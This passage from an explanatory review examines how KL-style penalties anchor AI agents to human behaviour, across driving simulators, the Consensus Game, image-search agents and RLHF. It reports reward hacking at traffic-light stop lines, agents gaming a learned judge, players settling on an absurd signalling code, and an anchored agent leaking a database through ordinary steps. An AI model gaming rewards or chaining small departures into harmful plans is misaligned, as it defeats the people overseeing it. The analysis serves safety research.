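| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
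| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |

The penalty on each action prevented disaster but brought no improvement. Applying the penalty to situations mattered much more here than the choice between KL and χ².

For the χ² version, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement over the original policy. The bound depends on how closely the estimated and true rewards correlate in the situations the original policy reaches. If the correlation is 0.8 and the χ² divergence is 1, an estimated improvement of one standard deviation guarantees a true improvement of at least half a standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

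This result does not cover piKL, which penalizes each choice separately. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty of that kind can guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward.

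## Does the method carry over from games to AI agents in the open world?

In games, human-regularized planners had a known score, an exact simulator, a fixed set of actions, thousands of recorded human games, and human partners who reward conventional play. An agent that drives a car, writes software or operates a computer has only substitutes for these. The closest tests so far are in simulated driving. Researchers have also applied piKL to language models' answers, and have rewarded an image-searching agent for working the way people do.

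### What takes the place of the game

| In the games | Driving | Writing software | Using a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known score | Arriving without a crash, plus courtesies that are hard to list | Automated tests, plus a reviewer's opinion | A person's or a model's judgment that the task is complete |
| Exact simulator | Simulated traffic with imperfect models of other drivers | A separate copy of the program that the agent can run and reset | Practice copies of some applications, but no way to take back a sent message |
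| Fixed actions | Steering and acceleration in small steps | Any text or command | Clicks and typing on screens that keep changing |
| Recorded games | Logs from cars with sensors | Public code, usually without the author's false starts | Few recordings of people at work |
| Partners who reward convention | Other road users | Colleagues who have to maintain the code | People who receive the agent's messages and files |

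The lack of a score in the open world matters most. A Diplomacy agent that departs from human play to gain points is still pursuing the game's actual goal. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) has no such true reward for driving. It rewards an agent only for reaching its destination and relies on human data for the rest of good driving, though Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can do this. The human anchor therefore supplies part of the goal as well as human conventions, and an agent with a small λ loses some of both.

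A learned reward is the usual alternative, but collecting more human judgments may not make it safe to search against. In Bakshi and Bose's robot tasks, a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons made hard search safe for opening a drawer, where hard search earned 948 and gentle search earned 899. But when the task was sliding a plate, hard search earned only 319 with the same number of comparisons, while gentle search earned 977.

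Even with the true reward and an exact simulator, searching harder can make a planner perform worse. When Bakshi and Bose tested such a planner on a simulated hopping robot, harder search lowered its reward from 575 to 396. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, so it missed falls that came later.

With free-form actions, the KL divergence also measures how far the agent's text departs from what the anchor would write, which may not match how much the effects differ. Renaming every variable in a program changes the text a lot, but the program still does the same thing. Changing one folder name in a command that deletes files may barely affect the divergence but can destroy someone's work.

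### Driving

Self-play has the same difficulty with conventions in driving as in Diplomacy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note, for example, that agents trained this way may drive closer together than people would find comfortable, because each was trained with copies of itself.

*Human-regularized PPO* (HR-PPO) modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to keep an agent's behavior close to human behavior. An imitation policy first learned from about 30 minutes of driving in 200 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. It chose among 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. A new policy then learned through self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The training objective gave the penalty a weight of λ = 0.06 and the ordinary PPO term a weight of 0.94.

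The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. Each policy controlled one vehicle while the others repeated their recorded movements.

| Policy | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play without an anchor | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| HR-PPO, self-play | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |
| HR-PPO, trained among recorded drivers | 72.7% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

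The anchor nearly halved collisions in self-play training. The agent without an anchor collided only 8.9% of the time when driving among copies of itself, so unfamiliar drivers accounted for much of its collision problem. An agent trained only by imitation had as few collisions as HR-PPO but reached its destination much less often.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that self-play works better than training among recorded drivers. The table only partly supports this, because the self-play agent reached its destination more often but also had more collisions than the agent trained among recorded drivers.

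HR-PPO differs from piKL in two ways. Its penalty acts only during training, like AlphaStar's, and it uses KL(τ‖π) instead of KL(π‖τ), where τ is the human-like anchor policy and π is the agent's policy. Suppose an agent follows the anchor half the time and otherwise makes a maneuver to which the anchor gives zero probability. The divergence is infinite in piKL but log 2 (0.69 nats) in HR-PPO. HR-PPO's penalty therefore encourages human driving maneuvers without ruling out new ones.

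In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a stronger anchor, an imitation model that is given the whole scene. The agent it guides is about one fiftieth of its size and is given only its own surroundings. They measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares agents' speeds, interactions and positions on the road with human recordings. Self-play without an anchor scored 0.710, HR-PPO 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766 but ran at about a tenth of SPACeR's speed.

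The reference model did not have to be very good. A small one that scored 0.636 still produced an agent that scored 0.732. Chang and colleagues see the reference model as a loose guide that the agent can improve on through practice.

Rewarding the agent for each action's log-probability under the reference model gave a realism score of 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 from the task reward alone, while a KL penalty raised the score to 0.73. The two methods differ because the average of log τ(a) equals −KL(π‖τ) minus the policy's entropy, where π is the agent's policy and τ is the reference model. Rewarding likely actions therefore also rewards the agent for being predictable. If 60% of drivers yield and 40% go first, the reward is highest for an agent that always yields, while the KL penalty is lowest for one that yields 60% of the time.

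In the largest test, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data used for the anchor. The reward was 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The table gives results for agents driving among recorded drivers. "At fault" excludes collisions such as a recorded car hitting the agent from behind.

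| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Completed the trip safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
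| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring a driving agent to thirty minutes of human driving cut its at-fault collisions by two thirds. The share of collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour also fell, from 23.3% to 2.0%. The overall success rate barely changed, though, partly because the anchored agent left the road more often.

Part of the improvement may come from slower driving. The anchored agents took 64 steps on average to finish a trip, compared with 38 for the others, whose reward gave them no incentive to drive slowly. A designer could also slow an agent down with a better reward. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, used nine reward terms to produce cautious, natural driving, but Cornelisse and colleagues did not include such an agent in the comparison.

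Recorded drivers are also a limited substitute for human partners because they cannot react. Agents trained among such recordings had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in this test, lower than any anchored self-play agent, but they did worse when they met copies of themselves. A low collision rate among recordings is therefore weak evidence that an agent would drive well among live drivers, and none of these three studies tested that.

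Other researchers are trying to train agents without an anchor. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together in computer-generated scenes, with no human trajectories. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on agents intended for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The agents learned to turn from the correct lane and to negotiate intersections without collisions, but they also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. An agent trained only with copies of itself could easily learn to expect such cooperation.

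Recordings of local human driving may also be unavailable. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a driving policy to a new city without human examples from that city.

### The Consensus Game

Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, applied piKL to answering questions. A language model can choose an answer from a list, or it can judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The two methods often disagree, so the researchers turned them into players in a game:

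1. A coin toss tells the first player, the *generator*, to give either a correct or an incorrect answer.
2. The generator picks an answer from the list.
3. The second player, the *discriminator*, sees only the answer and guesses how the coin landed.
4. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

The players could succeed with an absurd code. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could answer "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect", and the discriminator could learn to interpret the answers that way. This is an equilibrium, just as "always left" is in the two-convention game. To avoid it, piKL penalizes each player for departing from the language model's initial probabilities. After 5,000 rounds with λ = 0.1, the system ranks the answers by the players' final policies, without changing the language model.

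The table shows accuracy for LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta. The usual method picks the answer that the model finds most probable.

| Questions | Usual method | Generator before the game | Discriminator before the game | Generator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 44.9% |
| Difficult school science (ARC-Challenge) | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.1% |
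| High-school reading (RACE-High) | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.1% |
| Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH) | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

The game helped on the first three tests, but it produced only part of the improvement. In science, accuracy rose by 9.2 points over the usual method, and 7.4 of these came from the generator's starting policy. That policy already compares how probable an answer is when the prompt asks for a correct answer with how probable it is when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. The game added the remaining 1.8 points.

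On the HHH questions, the discriminator alone did better than either player did after the game. Anchoring the discriminator more strongly and the generator more weakly raised accuracy to 70.6%, but choosing those settings requires knowing which player to trust. On school mathematics, the method did about as well as a majority vote among the model's answers.

These results show that piKL can work with text when the list of answers is short. They are only indirect evidence about human-regularized agents, because the anchor is the model's own initial judgment and the score rewards agreement instead of truth. If both players start with the same mistake, they have no incentive to correct it.

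### Rewarding a humanlike search

In *HaPRL*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. An agent rewarded only for correct answers can look in the wrong place, guess correctly and still earn full reward. To discourage this, the researchers recorded people's pointer movements and zooms as they searched the images to answer 1,104 questions. They then turned each recording into a short text listing where the person looked and what they found.

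During training, the agent makes eight attempts at each question. If an answer is correct, another model compares the attempt with the human search for the same image. It scores the attempt on criteria such as whether the agent looked for the right object and found enough evidence. The reward is a weighted average of these scores, between 0 and 1, and an incorrect answer gets no reward.

The table shows average accuracy on six tests. The original models answered without zooming. The other two columns come from models that first learned to zoom by imitating another agent's searches.

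| Model | Original | Rewarded for correct answers only | HaPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.1% | 34.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0% | 44.3% | 50.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 40.2% | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.1% | 41.5% | 47.8% |

The human recordings account for most of the gain on the smallest Qwen model. Accuracy was 36.4% when the judge scored searches without a human example, and fell to 28.6% when it was given a human search for a different question.

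However, a human recording also shows the judge where the evidence is. The comparisons do not include a judge given only that location, so it is unclear how much the agent gains from searching like a person and how much from knowing where to look.

A KL penalty requires an anchor that gives every action a probability in every situation, whereas Chen and colleagues' judge needs only one human example per question. The judge can also reward a good search that takes different steps from the example. But this reward does not preserve the variety of human behavior, since an agent could earn the highest reward by always searching the same way.

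The judged reward also limits the penalty for acting strangely. A strange search that finds the right answer always gets at least as much reward as a humanlike search that fails, whereas piKL can rule out an action entirely if the anchor gives it zero probability. Because the judge is a learned model, an agent may find ways to get high scores from it without searching well.

### KL penalties in language-model training

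Many developers already train language models with an objective like piKL's. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model learns which answers people prefer. The language model then learns to maximize

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a whole answer, r(y) is its reward, π_ref is a reference model and β corresponds to λ. Bakshi and Bose make the same comparison for their robot planner.

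The reference is usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. That model learned partly from human writing, but its developers may already have changed its behavior a good deal, so staying close to it is different from acting like a person. The penalty also applies only during training, as in AlphaStar.

Some recipes leave out the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 method for training models to reason, does so because its developers considered the penalty unnecessary for models that move far from their starting point anyway. HaPRL keeps a KL term toward a reference model alongside its judged reward, but gives that term a weight of only 0.003.

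A designer can also add search at each choice by having a model propose several actions and picking the one with the highest estimated reward. Some developers of robot models do this. The result always stays fairly close to the model's proposals, since picking the best of 16 adds a KL divergence of at most log 16, or 2.8 nats. But in one of Bakshi and Bose's tests, using a reward model trained on 500 comparisons to pick from 16 or more proposals gave worse actions than picking one at random.

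### Arguments for and against transfer

Cornelisse and colleagues argue that many real tasks resemble Diplomacy more than chess because people have their own aims but also need to coordinate. Writing a reward for every convention takes a lot of work, and a small mistake in a reward can produce strange behavior. They think an agent can learn the conventions from a little human data and practice in simulation. Chang and colleagues likewise argue that self-driving cars have to be predictable to the people around them.

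Another argument for transfer is that people leave plenty of records to learn from. However, finished work, such as published code, is more plentiful than records of the steps behind it. Chen and colleagues, for example, had to build their own platform to record searches. The amount of data needed seems to depend on the task. In driving, data beyond the first three hours brought little benefit, while HaPRL's accuracy rose from 36.6% with 200 recordings to 44.3% with 1,104 and had not leveled off.

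The main argument against transfer is that superhuman work may require actions no person has tried. Silver and colleagues made this case for Go, where AlphaGo Zero found variations unknown to professionals. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their agents drove much better than the imitation policies that anchored them, so an anchor need not limit an agent to its own level of performance. But driving better than a weak imitator does not show that an anchored agent can discover something new.

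New work can also consist of familiar steps. A mathematician may prove a new theorem with ordinary lines of algebra, and an anchored agent might do the same. Harmful plans can be made of ordinary steps too. An agent could leak an entire database through normal actions such as opening a file, copying it and sending it to someone. Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin example shows that small departures from a sensible policy can add up to serious harm.

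Long tasks make this worse. If an agent diverges from its anchor by only 0.01 nats per step, the divergence totals 100 nats over 10,000 steps. That is enough for the agent to reliably carry out a plan that the anchor would produce about once in 10⁴³ attempts.

Developers may also weaken the penalty to get better results. In Diplomacy, piKL-HedgeBot was much stronger with a weak penalty (a small λ). A company whose agents compete on the number of tasks they finish would have a similar incentive. Driving is different because the anchor reduced collisions, and a company may have to pay for the collisions its cars cause. Developers are therefore most likely to keep a strong penalty where they suffer the consequences of their agents' strange behavior.
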